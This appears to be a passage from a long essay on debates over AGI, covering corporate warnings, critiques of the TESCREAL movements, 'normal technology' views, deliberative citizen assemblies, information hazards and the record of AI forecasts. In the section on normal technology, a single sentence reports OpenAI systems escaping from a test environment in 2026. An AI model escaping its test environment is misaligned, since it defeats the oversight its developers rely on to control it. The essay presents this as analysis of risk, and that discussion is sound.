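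Companies may also gain from the laws that follow a warning. In Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023), the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders pointed out that the rules Altman and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta were asking for would be expensive to comply with, which would protect large companies from start-ups. In Europe, meanwhile, large American companies were pleading for their general-purpose AI to be exempt from the strictest rules. They seemed to want to choose their regulations more than they wanted to be regulated. That is a good reason to distrust the remedies they propose, but the danger could still be real even if companies profit from warning about it.

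### Gebru and Torres on the ideologies behind AGI

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team until a dispute over the risks of large language models. In 2024 she and the philosopher Émile Torres published a paper asking why anyone wants to build AGI. They argued that the main driver is a group of overlapping movements they called TESCREAL, after the initials of transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to improve human beings, effective altruists try to do the most good with limited resources, and longtermists give great moral weight to people who may live in the far future.

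According to Jaiswal's summary of the paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), Gebru and Torres trace these movements through transhumanism to twentieth-century eugenicists, and find the same preoccupation with intelligence and some of the same prejudices. They see hope for a machine-made utopia and fear of a machine-made apocalypse as parts of the same outlook, since many who warn of doom also think the possible benefits are worth the risk. A company can then call itself a safety organisation while releasing unsafe products. DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, says on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle* that the movement uses the language of safety to evade accountability.

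If something close to a religion drives the race to AGI, many of the people in it presumably mean what they say, which is hard to reconcile with the accusation of insincerity.

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts that many arguments in Silicon Valley rest on shared assumptions, for example that human minds are not unique and that the future will soon become very strange. But people who share these assumptions can want opposite things. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, and the investor Marc Andreessen both count as TESCREAL, yet Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks delay kills people whom AI could have saved. Brennan also notes that many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. In Brennan's view, the real disagreement is factual, because anyone who thought AI might kill everybody in thirty years would worry about it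 whatever their philosophy.

Brennan is mostly right about this. The history of an idea can explain why wealthy people fund it and whose interests they overlook, but it can't show that the idea is false.

Gebru and Torres also argue, without relying on history, that an undefined system like AGI cannot be made safe. Engineers can test a system built for a specific purpose, they say, because they know what it should do and under what conditions, but nobody can design adequate tests for a machine that will supposedly do anything. They ask researchers to build well-defined systems instead. Engineers can reply that a general system can still be tested for particular dangers, such as whether it helps people make weapons, though passing such tests shows only that it lacks the dangers somebody thought to look for. Many of the people Gebru and Torres criticise fear general systems for much the same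 reason.

### AGI as a goal for research

A larger group made the case against the concept without accusing anyone of eugenics. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, are sixteen researchers from universities, non-profits and companies including Google and Hugging Face. They describe six traps that talk of AGI makes worse:

- **Illusion of consensus.** People who use the same word assume that they want the same thing.
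- **Bad science.** With a vague goal, almost any result can count as progress.
- **Presumed neutrality.** Definitions that look technical hide choices about what is valuable.
- **Goal lottery.** Money, fashion or luck can make a goal popular without making it worthwhile.
- **Generality debt.** Researchers who aim for a system that does everything can put off deciding what it is for.
- **Exclusion.** Other disciplines and the people who will live with the results have little say in the goal.

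OpenAI publicly defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, but it reportedly agreed with Microsoft that AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to pursue many specific goals and to spread computing power among them more evenly. They concede that a better definition of AGI might avoid the traps they describe, but they still prefer to drop AGI as a goal. AGI often attracts people because it offers the whole field a single vision, which is what the group objects to. People now attach so many hopes and fears to the term that anyone can use it to ask for more power and resources.

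Their argument is compatible with worrying about AI. Someone who wants governments to prohibit superintelligence could also agree that researchers should stop aiming at AGI. Vagueness about AGI also harms a warning less than it harms a research programme, because someone who fears a machine that can copy itself onto other computers can name and test for that ability without mentioning AGI.

The group also says that researchers have a "unique responsibility to help distinguish hype from reality." A researcher can do this without predicting anything.

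### AI as normal technology

Critics of AGI need some other account of where AI is going. The best known is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool that people can and should keep control of, and that it will change society over decades. A normal technology can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet as examples. They consider superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, incoherent.

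In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish inventing new AI methods from developing products and from the slower process of people and organisations learning to use them. Electricity took nearly forty years to show up in productivity statistics, because factory owners first had to redesign their factories. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One tool for predicting sepsis, which had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

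Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient. They oppose drastic measures that assume superintelligence will be hard to control, because they think such measures would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They also think there is a limit to how far ahead anyone should look. People at the start of the Industrial Revolution, they say, could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted computers.

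AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes nearly all of this, including the slow spread of advanced AI, the limits on its progress and the idea that people can control an AI system without first giving it the right goals. The disagreement is partly about which consequence matters most. Narayanan and Kapoor have a strong argument against sudden mass unemployment, because a hospital or law firm cannot reorganise overnight. Their argument is weaker against loss of control, which could begin inside an AI company without any other organisation adopting the technology. They locate most of the risk in the use of AI rather than its development, but the OpenAI systems that escaped in the summer of 2026 did so from a test environment.

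The essay also shows why it is unwise to judge a view by who benefits from it. A company that sells AI might want the public to think its product could end the world, but it might equally want governments to believe AI is a normal technology that needs no drastic regulation. A review in the online law journal Jotwell points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's case against drastic measures does not apply to laws on present harms such as deepfakes, lost jobs and environmental damage.

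### Whether fear of the future crowds out present harms

In a 2023 editorial, *Nature* asked people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday while AI posed risks today. *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes the editorial. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna suggests asking anyone who talks about AGI's promise or threat which social problems they want to hide. The editorial and Hanna both assume that attention to one kind of harm reduces attention to another, which researchers can at least partly test.

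Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. They assigned each participant either to a control group that read nothing or to a group that read five news headlines with short introductions on one theme: AI as a catastrophic threat, its immediate harms or its benefits. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

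The frightening headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines distracted people from AI's immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how they changed, with *p*-values adjusted for the many hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested. A value below 0.05 is the usual standard for ruling out chance.

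| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000) | Study 3 (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1–5 | +0.18 (*p* < 0.01) | – | +0.12 (*p* = 0.22) |
| Capability, 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 (*p* = 0.56) |
| Likelihood, 1–10 | – | +0.36 (*p* = 0.37) | +0.07 (*p* = 0.71) |
| Impact, 1–10 | – | −0.42 (*p* = 0.051) | +0.11 (*p* = 0.67) |

The only sign of distraction was a drop in perceived impact in the second study, which just missed the standard and did not recur in the larger third study. The only clear effect was in the opposite direction. People in the first study who had read about catastrophe thought AI more capable of causing immediate harm too. In the third study, every group also thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

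This is good evidence against the idea that a frightening article makes readers care less about bias or lost jobs, at least in the few minutes after they read it. It is weaker evidence about public debate, because participants could rate every harm as serious, while newspapers have limited space. The experiment also compared frightening headlines with no headlines, whereas critics worry that such stories replace reports about present harms. Participants thought existential risks would have about the same impact as immediate ones if they occurred, which is puzzling, since extinction would kill everyone. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes put the result more cautiously than the paper's title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present ones.

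A survey of this kind cannot show how foundations spend money or how legislators spend their time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same reservation about funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies the social effects of automated decisions, notes that Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on aligning AI with its makers' intentions. This diverted money from present harms only if some of it would otherwise have been spent on them, and a foundation worried about extinction might have spent it on pandemics instead.

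Legislators, too, still seem to pay attention to present harms. Swoboda and colleagues point out that California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They accept that there may be some trade-offs. For example, the effort a company spends on removing bias from training data might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not mobilised the public in a lasting way, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health than when they hear about extinction. If this is right, campaigners who fear extinction have a practical reason to talk about present harms.

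### Baum's proposal for a reconciliation

In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Seth Baum (2018) of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute tried to end the quarrel between the two sides, which he called presentists and futurists. He observed that they can start from the same principle. People who oppose racial bias in sentencing believe that everyone's life matters equally, and some futurists extend that belief to people not yet born, who may vastly outnumber the living. These futurists conclude that bias today matters less than the survival of humanity, which can sound callous to the people affected by that bias.

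Baum thought the more important division was between "societalists," who want AI to benefit society, and "intellectualists," who develop it for its own sake. Presentists and futurists who care about society could work together on three things:

1. They could make it normal for AI researchers to care about the effects of their work. Baum suggested starting with present harms, which are an easier sell, and expected the habit to last as more advanced systems arrived.
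2. They could do technical research that makes any AI system safer. His example was a 2016 paper on preventing accidents, whose lead author was Dario Amodei.
3. They could bring people who understand AI into government and create institutions that would still be useful when the technology changed.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the present harms of AI may make other existential risks worse, which is another reason to cooperate. The gap between the factions has also narrowed. Hubinger's estimate covers the next ten years, so most of the people at risk are already alive, and nobody needs a theory about unborn generations to care about them.

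Baum's plan is sensible as far as it goes, but it leaves out what most angers the critics. It divides people by their aims, so Gebru, who wants AI to benefit society, and OpenAI, which says it wants the same, would both be societalists. But Gebru, AI Now and Ball object to who holds power. Schneier and Sanders come closer to answering them by proposing old-fashioned limits on corporate power and a publicly run alternative to the companies' AI, which could help with both kinds of harm.

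Opponents in this dispute sometimes support the same policy. Brennan notes that Torres, who regards the TESCREAL movements as profoundly dangerous, supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Yudkowsky, one of the people Torres has criticised most, also wants to stop the research.

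## Who should hold the debate, and how openly

Critics such as Gebru and AI Now ask what entitles a few executives and engineers to decide for everyone else. Researchers who accept a duty to discuss the consequences of their work must also choose whom to discuss them with. Some would give the public the facts and let it decide. Others want the people affected to take part from the beginning, before money and careers depend on the result. A third group would keep some of the discussion among specialists, because public discussion can itself do harm.

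### Teller's reply to Szilard

In early July 1945 Szilard was asking scientists on the atomic bomb project to sign a petition to the president opposing the bomb's use on Japan on moral grounds. Edward Teller, later known as the father of the hydrogen bomb, refused. Teller (1945) wrote in *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request* that "the accident that we worked out this dreadful thing" should not give scientists a voice in its use. He argued that responsibility had to pass to "the people as a whole," which could happen only if they knew the facts. He felt entitled to work for only one cause, an end to secrecy about the broad issues.

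This is hard to fault in principle. Being able to calculate the size of an explosion does not qualify a physicist to judge whether Japan is about to surrender, or how many people it is right to kill to shorten a war. An engineer who can train a powerful AI model can explain a good deal about it, but she has no special insight into how much risk of catastrophe other people should accept in return for better medicine, and in a democracy she has one vote like everyone else.

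In July 1945, however, the principle gave Teller a reason to do nothing. He expected the secrecy to end "as soon as the military situation permits it," but it lasted until after Hiroshima. Until then, the people he wanted to decide did not know there was a decision to make, so the few officials who did know made it. Teller also gave his own opinion in the same letter, writing that using the bomb in combat "might even be the best thing" because it could convince everybody that the next war would be fatal. A scientist who disclaims any say in the decision at such a moment in effect supports whatever the people in charge already plan.

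Szilard (1945) had answered this argument in the letter he sent out with the petition, *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*. He wrote that the public's ignorance "increases our responsibility," because only the scientists could form an opinion and declare it. He reminded his colleagues that many of them blamed individual Germans for failing to protest against their country's crimes, although protesters there had risked their lives and the scientists risked only their managers' displeasure. Szilard allowed that the petition might have little chance of changing anything, but he wanted their objection on record. The final version, Szilard's *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), carried 69 signatures besides his own.

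Teller admitted that he worked on the bomb because the problems interested him. He said that if Szilard convinced him, he would quit working but would hardly start protesting. (Another transcription has "keep working" instead of "quit working," but Teller had just written that a sense of duty could keep him out of such work, which supports "quit.") He could more easily imagine a duty to refrain from the work than a duty to speak against his government's plans.

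Half a century later, Teller partly changed his mind. In memoirs quoted in *Martian perspectives* (Wellerstein, 2012), he conceded that Szilard was right about the scientists' special responsibility and that Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, was right that they knew too little about politics. Teller now thought they should have worked out how to demonstrate the bomb over Tokyo and sent the plan to President Truman. Wellerstein points out that the project put enormous effort into making the bombs deadlier and none into the technical problem of using one to end the war without bloodshed. Teller's suggestion is a good one, because scientists can give a government more options without claiming the right to choose among them. For example, an AI researcher who wants elected leaders to decide whether to slow AI development could work out how one country would check that another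 had slowed.

Staff at the leading AI companies now talk about informing the public in terms close to Teller's. Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops* (2026) describes a panel of national security experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and quotes a wish to convey "the inside view of how crazy fast this feels." But knowing how fast it feels does not tell a voter what the companies' unreleased systems can do. If she learns this only when the companies release a system, she is in the same position as the Americans who learned about the bomb from the news of Hiroshima.

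### Who was discussing AGI

The political theorist Landemore observes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that technology leaders keep saying "we" must decide AI's future. For a long time, only a small group of academics wrote seriously about the ethics of AGI. In 2021 the journal *AI & Society* published a discourse analysis of their work, a close reading of many texts for recurring themes and positions.

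In 2019 the researcher searched two databases, Engineering Village for technical writing and PhilPapers for philosophy and related subjects. The search was for works that mentioned ethics together with AGI, superintelligence or similar terms. The researcher ended up with 81 articles and books, 38 from the technical database, 39 from the philosophical one and four from both, then read and reread them, grouping passages into themes without fixing the categories in advance.

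Both groups thought AGI ethics was mainly about preventing human extinction or some other permanent disaster, and that people alive today owe a great deal to future generations. Both wanted to understand consciousness better, since a conscious machine might suffer or bear responsibility for its actions. They also expected AGI to blur the line between people and machines.

Technical and philosophical writers disagreed about who should be in charge. The technical writers thought the public had no experience of anything like AGI to reason from, and feared that frightened voters would push politicians who understood little about technology to pass short-sighted rules. They wanted technical experts to have more authority. The philosophical writers doubted that technical experts would use power any better than other people. Some also questioned whether anybody can be an expert on a machine that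 nobody has built, which is a serious objection to government by AGI experts.

The study sorted works by database, not by their authors' training, so some of the contrast between the technical side and the philosophers may come from how the two databases catalogue papers. Stuart Armstrong, for example, is the first author of both a paper quoted for the technical side's doubts about democracy and one quoted for the philosophers' doubts about experts.

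The study deliberately left out journalism, blogs and company documents, although much of the argument about AGI takes place there. Social scientists and humanities scholars outside philosophy had written little on the subject. A search of academic databases could not have found contributions from laypeople, but even the writers who favoured democracy were debating on the public's behalf.

### Taking part from the start

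Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten gave the best-known account of how to include other people in *Developing a Framework for Responsible Innovation* (2013). By responsible innovation they mean looking after the future by taking shared charge of science and technology in the present. It has four parts:

- **Anticipation.** Researchers ask "what if?" systematically and consider several possible futures, without trying to predict a single one.
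- **Reflexivity.** They examine their own aims and assumptions, and accept that other people may see the issue differently.
- **Inclusion.** They bring the public and other affected people into the discussion early, including discussion of what the research is for.
- **Responsiveness.** They can change course as a result, and do.

The framework grew partly out of a British project on cooling the planet by releasing particles high in the atmosphere. Its engineers wanted to test a balloon holding up a hose about a kilometre long, which would spray only water. The funders made the test conditional on a review by an outside panel, which asked for more work on public engagement and on where the research might lead. The team postponed the test, then cancelled it in 2012, partly because of a dispute over a patent application.

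The test was almost harmless, so a researcher with Teller's view of responsibility might have run it and explained the results afterwards. Stilgoe and his colleagues wanted people to discuss the purpose of the research while the engineers could still change it. That was possible because a public funder could withhold permission. The companies building AGI rely mostly on private money, and a public discussion with no power over them can include many people without changing what the companies do.

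### What happened when citizens deliberated

EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an assembly that EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held for French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses, and 734 people completed a questionnaire. Of these, 177 were willing and free to attend, and the organisers chose 40 by a lottery weighted for age, sex, education and political leaning. Over four days the participants heard from experts and two members of parliament, listed eight groups of issues, narrowed them to five and approved 20 proposals.

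The participants asked for a federal AI office, an independent body to audit ethical practice, a label for work made by people, and a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. In their preamble, they called for limits on the decisions AI systems can make on their own. But none of their 20 proposals deals directly with losing control of advanced AI, even though 63 per cent of those who answered the questionnaire were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. The participants may have thought other problems more urgent. Their introduction to the subject may also have influenced their choices, since it covered the history of AI, how it works, what resources it needs, open models and Swiss initiatives.

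According to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), the major weakness of citizens' assemblies is that they depend on sponsors and organisers, who choose the experts and set the priorities. Assemblies seldom redefine the question they are given. In Lausanne, EPFL's own AI centre helped pay for the assembly, and one of its professors gave the introduction. Participants left with a more favourable view of AI and asked for lasting funding for AI research, naming EPFL as an example. This doesn't prove that anyone steered them. They rated the centre's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and questionnaire respondents already trusted universities far more than technology companies before the assembly began. But participants can't easily notice options that nobody presents to them.

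A larger exercise the same month had closer ties to industry. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes a forum of 503 people in the United States and India on AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. Its partners were Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. The forum used deliberative polling, in which participants read balanced briefing materials, talk in small groups and question experts, to learn what people think once they are informed. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. They became more open to these uses if there were safeguards, such as requiring an agent to ask for approval before it completes an action.

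These are sensible views, but the forum discussed how companies should develop and deploy agents, which assumes they will. A month earlier, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab had asked members of the public to discuss the provisions of an actual law, Colorado's AI act. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado took part, with control groups for comparison. The act covers algorithms that make decisions about people, which are a long way from AGI.

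Assemblies are also small and slow. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested whether AI agents could speak for people who do not have the time. They had 746 people help divide an AI safety budget among four priorities in three ways: arguing their own case in a discussion with four AI agents, sending an agent that had interviewed them to argue for them, or giving their views to a single AI model that wrote the policy alone. Most preferred to take part themselves, although even then they were debating only with AI agents, not other people. Sending an agent was the next best choice. It closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct participation, and 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness.

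Anthis and colleagues also ran 5,947 discussions among agents representing simulated people, to see who got their way. If *p* is the share of the budget a person wants for each priority and *g* is the share the group finally gives it, both in per cent, then

similarity = 100 − ½ × (the sum of the differences between *p* and *g*, ignoring signs).

If someone wants a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 but each priority gets 25, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, which add up to 40 and give a similarity of 80. The simulated people came closer to their preferred budget if they told their agents to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their figures. Agents that spoke later did better, as did those that ran on Anthropic's Claude. Confident talkers also have an advantage in human meetings, but there the other participants can at least see it happening.

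In an earlier test, agents that had to write rules for swarms of AI agents agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the first opportunity. Such easy agreement is a bad sign in a method meant for contested questions, and whether to build AGI is highly contested.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, propose putting something close to that question to a global citizens' assembly. They compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can bring down a stag only if all of them hold their positions. Each hunter prefers a share of the stag to a hare, and chases a hare only if she doubts that the others will stay. Landemore and Tang argue that companies and governments would likewise rather slow down together than race, but need assurance that their rivals will slow down too. Evaluators engaged by the companies,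 who judge them by the companies' own thresholds, cannot give a rival government that assurance. Landemore and Tang therefore want the assembly to be independent of both the companies and national governments, so that all sides can believe it.

This works only if the race is a stag hunt, because reassurance would not sway a government that would rather win than slow down together. Citizens also could not tell whether a data centre was breaking an agreement, and would depend on inspectors as much as ministers do. But citizens could say with some authority how much risk people are willing to accept, which inspectors cannot. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign similarly wants to make global citizen deliberation central to international AI governance.

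### The argument for discretion

Some people who take the dangers most seriously would rather not discuss all of them in public. Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) gave them terms for this concern. It defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help somebody cause it. The information may be detailed data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, or only a general idea, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb. Sometimes the information is already public, and the harm comes from drawing attention to it. Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote in a 1999 memo that his side had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

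Public warnings about AGI seldom contain dangerous data, but they can draw attention to the technology. For example, a military leader who hears that superintelligence would be uncontrollable may mainly remember that it would be powerful.

Bostrom took up the danger of a race in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He expected the short-term effects of openness to be mostly good, but thought the longer-term effects depended on what developers were open about. Sharing safety methods and stating their goals looked beneficial. Sharing source code, scientific results and possibly information about capabilities could narrow the gap between competitors just as advanced AI arrived. A developer with a two-year lead can spend six months on safety and stay ahead, while one with a one-month lead would fall behind. This complicates the duty to discuss, because the public most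 needs researchers to say what their machines can do, and Bostrom was unsure about that kind of openness.

Seth Baum was more worried about how AI researchers would react. In *On the Promotion of Safe and Socially Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2017), he argued that attempts to make them care about safety can backfire. Researchers may become defensive if they feel that outsiders are accusing them of recklessness, and may look for ways around rules they resent. Baum wanted campaigners to study what motivates researchers and choose their messages accordingly. His advice is more about tact than secrecy, but it does favour talking to colleagues before newspapers.

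The main objection to private discussion is that outsiders cannot correct its mistakes. Secrecy helped the Allies in the war because it left German scientists with a wrong figure for carbon. AI researchers who shared their reasoning only within a trusted circle would leave their own errors uncorrected in the same way. Members of such a circle also tend to know and fund one another, so they may share an error without noticing it. Private discussion gives the people who would bear the risk no chance to object.

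The fear of drawing attention to AGI is also a much weaker reason to avoid open debate than it once was. A similar fear made sense in 1939, when few people had thought of a nuclear chain reaction, and perhaps in the 1990s for AGI. By 2026 several of the world's richest companies were advertising AGI as their goal, so military leaders didn't need researchers' warnings to learn about it. Researchers should still withhold dangerous technical details. For example, a researcher who finds a reliable way to make a model help with a biological weapon should not publish the method, but she can explain why the danger matters without it.

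Open debate is harder when the public's decision depends on information that should stay confidential, such as how close an unreleased system is to doing AI research by itself. Anthis and colleagues suggest that agents could represent people in decisions that rely on private information. But people who could not read the discussion could not tell whether their agents had argued well or given in at the first opportunity. It might be better for a public body to decide in advance which test results would require a company to stop, and for inspectors to check the results in private. People could then agree to the rule without seeing the confidential results, but this would work only if someone had foreseen which results would matter.

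## Whether researchers can foresee the consequences

A researcher cannot have a duty to foresee what nobody could foresee. If forecasts about AGI are no better than guesses, a conscientious researcher who tries to predict its effects in 2050 is wasting her time, and she may mislead people if she publishes her conclusions.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge set out the general problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, people can easily change it, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies have invested in it and customers have arranged their lives around it, so change is slow and expensive. In 1900 a city council could easily have kept cars out of the centre, but nobody had counted the deaths or measured the fumes. By 1970 those figures were available, but millions of people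 lived in suburbs where they could not manage without a car.

Collingridge doubted that anyone could forecast social effects well enough to resolve the dilemma, so he advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes show up quickly and are easy to reverse. This is good advice for many uses of AI, since a hospital can stop using a bad diagnostic program. It is harder to follow for AGI if the warnings are right, because a machine that outwits its overseers, or a government that has used one to escape all opposition, would not let anyone correct the mistake. Following the advice would still require someone to predict which steps cannot be undone.

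How much researchers can foresee depends on what they are trying to predict. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive, what tasks machines will be able to do, and how society will be affected have different track records.

### When AGI will arrive

De Garis predicted in 1989 that machines would match the human brain within a generation or two. About twenty years later, he estimated the brain's processing rate in *The Artilect War*. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 10⁴ connections that carry at most 10 bits per second, so it processes about 10¹⁶ bits per second. He correctly wrote that the best supercomputers were close to that rate. The fastest passed 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2011.

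He also extrapolated Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two. He expected each bit to occupy a single atom by about 2020, when a handheld device would store a trillion trillion bits. Physicists at IBM stored a bit on one atom in 2017, but only close to absolute zero. Commercial drives in 2026 hold less than a hundred-millionth of what he predicted.

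This error hardly affected his larger forecast. De Garis thought that nanotechnology would first have to reveal how the brain works, and that engineers would then evolve and grow circuits like it. Engineers instead got machines to converse and write software by training neural networks on ordinary chips, without understanding the brain. "A generation or two" from 1989 extends to about 2049, so his date may turn out to be correct for reasons he did not give. His reasoning would still have been a poor guide to preparation, because anyone who followed it would have studied nanotechnology and artificial embryology.

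Surveys gather many people's guesses rather than relying on one person's reasoning. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2025) describe a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the typical respondent gave even odds of human-level AI by some time between 2040 and 2050. They warned the hundred most cited AI researchers by letter that the results would reflect researchers' actual views only "if we get nearly everybody to express their opinion," but just 29 replied.

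Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, has run the best-known series of surveys. Her team asks people who have recently published at leading AI conferences when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) compares the first three surveys. The last column gives the median estimate of the chance, if such machines are built, of an extremely bad long-run outcome such as human extinction.

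| Edition | Respondents | Response rate | Even chance of such machines by | Extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% |

The estimated date moved by one year in the first six years and by thirteen years in the next fourteen months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Grace and colleagues invited authors from six publications in 2023 instead of two, but those from the original two gave much the same answers as the rest, so the new respondents do not explain the change. The researchers were probably responding sensibly to new evidence. But if a few products could move the date so far, the earlier estimates did not contain much information. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the views of respondents to the 2024 edition as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner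 than we thought."

The answers also depend heavily on the wording. In 2023, half the respondents named the year by which they thought machines would have a 50 per cent chance of reaching the milestone, and their combined answer was 17 years away. The other half gave the chance for particular years, and their combined answer was 34 years away. Grace and colleagues also asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. This ought to be nearly the same event as doing every task, but the combined answer was 2116, about seventy years later than the answer for tasks, and they do not know why. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that the published dates also depend on how the analyst fits a curve to each person's answers and then combines the curves.

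Low response rates are a smaller problem than they look. Grace and colleagues kept their invitations vague to avoid attracting only people with strong views about the future, and found no sign that those who declined would have changed the results much. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace complains that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods. The main weakness is that being an expert in building AI does not make someone an expert in forecasting it, and better methods would not fix that.

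Nothing that happened by late 2026 settles whether the 2047 forecast is right. Machines could not yet do every task better and more cheaply than people, since "every task" includes physical work such as wiring a house.

Professional AI forecasters have not agreed on a date either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happened, the expert expected it in 2050, with a one in four chance of it happening by 2039 and a one in four chance of it happening after 2065. The institute collected these forecasts in April and May.

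The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expects much faster progress. In April its members Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland brought forward their estimates of when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI programmers. Kokotajlo's estimate moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In August he gave even odds that AI would outperform a company's entire human research staff before 2029. By November the whole group thought this would probably happen in 2027 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). An automated research staff is not quite AGI, but the group expects it to set off an intelligence explosion.

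In 2026, careful forecasters with access to the same news disagreed by about twenty years on when AGI would arrive. This is a poor basis for telling people either that AGI is about to arrive or that they need not worry.

### What the machines will be able to do

Forecasts of particular abilities do better, at least over a year or so. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast of scores on five tests related to AI research was mostly accurate. Many of those forecasters were junior AI professionals who expected human-level machines by 2040. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions over 18 months and concluded that the general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world politics, had underestimated AI most. AI experts had also underestimated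 it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to arrive within six to eighteen months. Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, so he had something to gain from this result, but he also reported that his own forecasts had been too low.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked a panel of experts to predict AI progress on software tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, where length is the time a human expert would need. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted that it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours.

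Over longer periods, researchers have misjudged the order of events as well as the speed. The respondents in 2016 gave even odds that AI would write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), 296 researchers from a similar population, surveyed three years later, said 2034, perhaps because language models had improved so much. In 2023, Grace's respondents thought machines would be able to wire a new house in 17 years and prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in 22. The last of the survey's 39 tasks, in their view, would be solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, which they expected to take 27 years.

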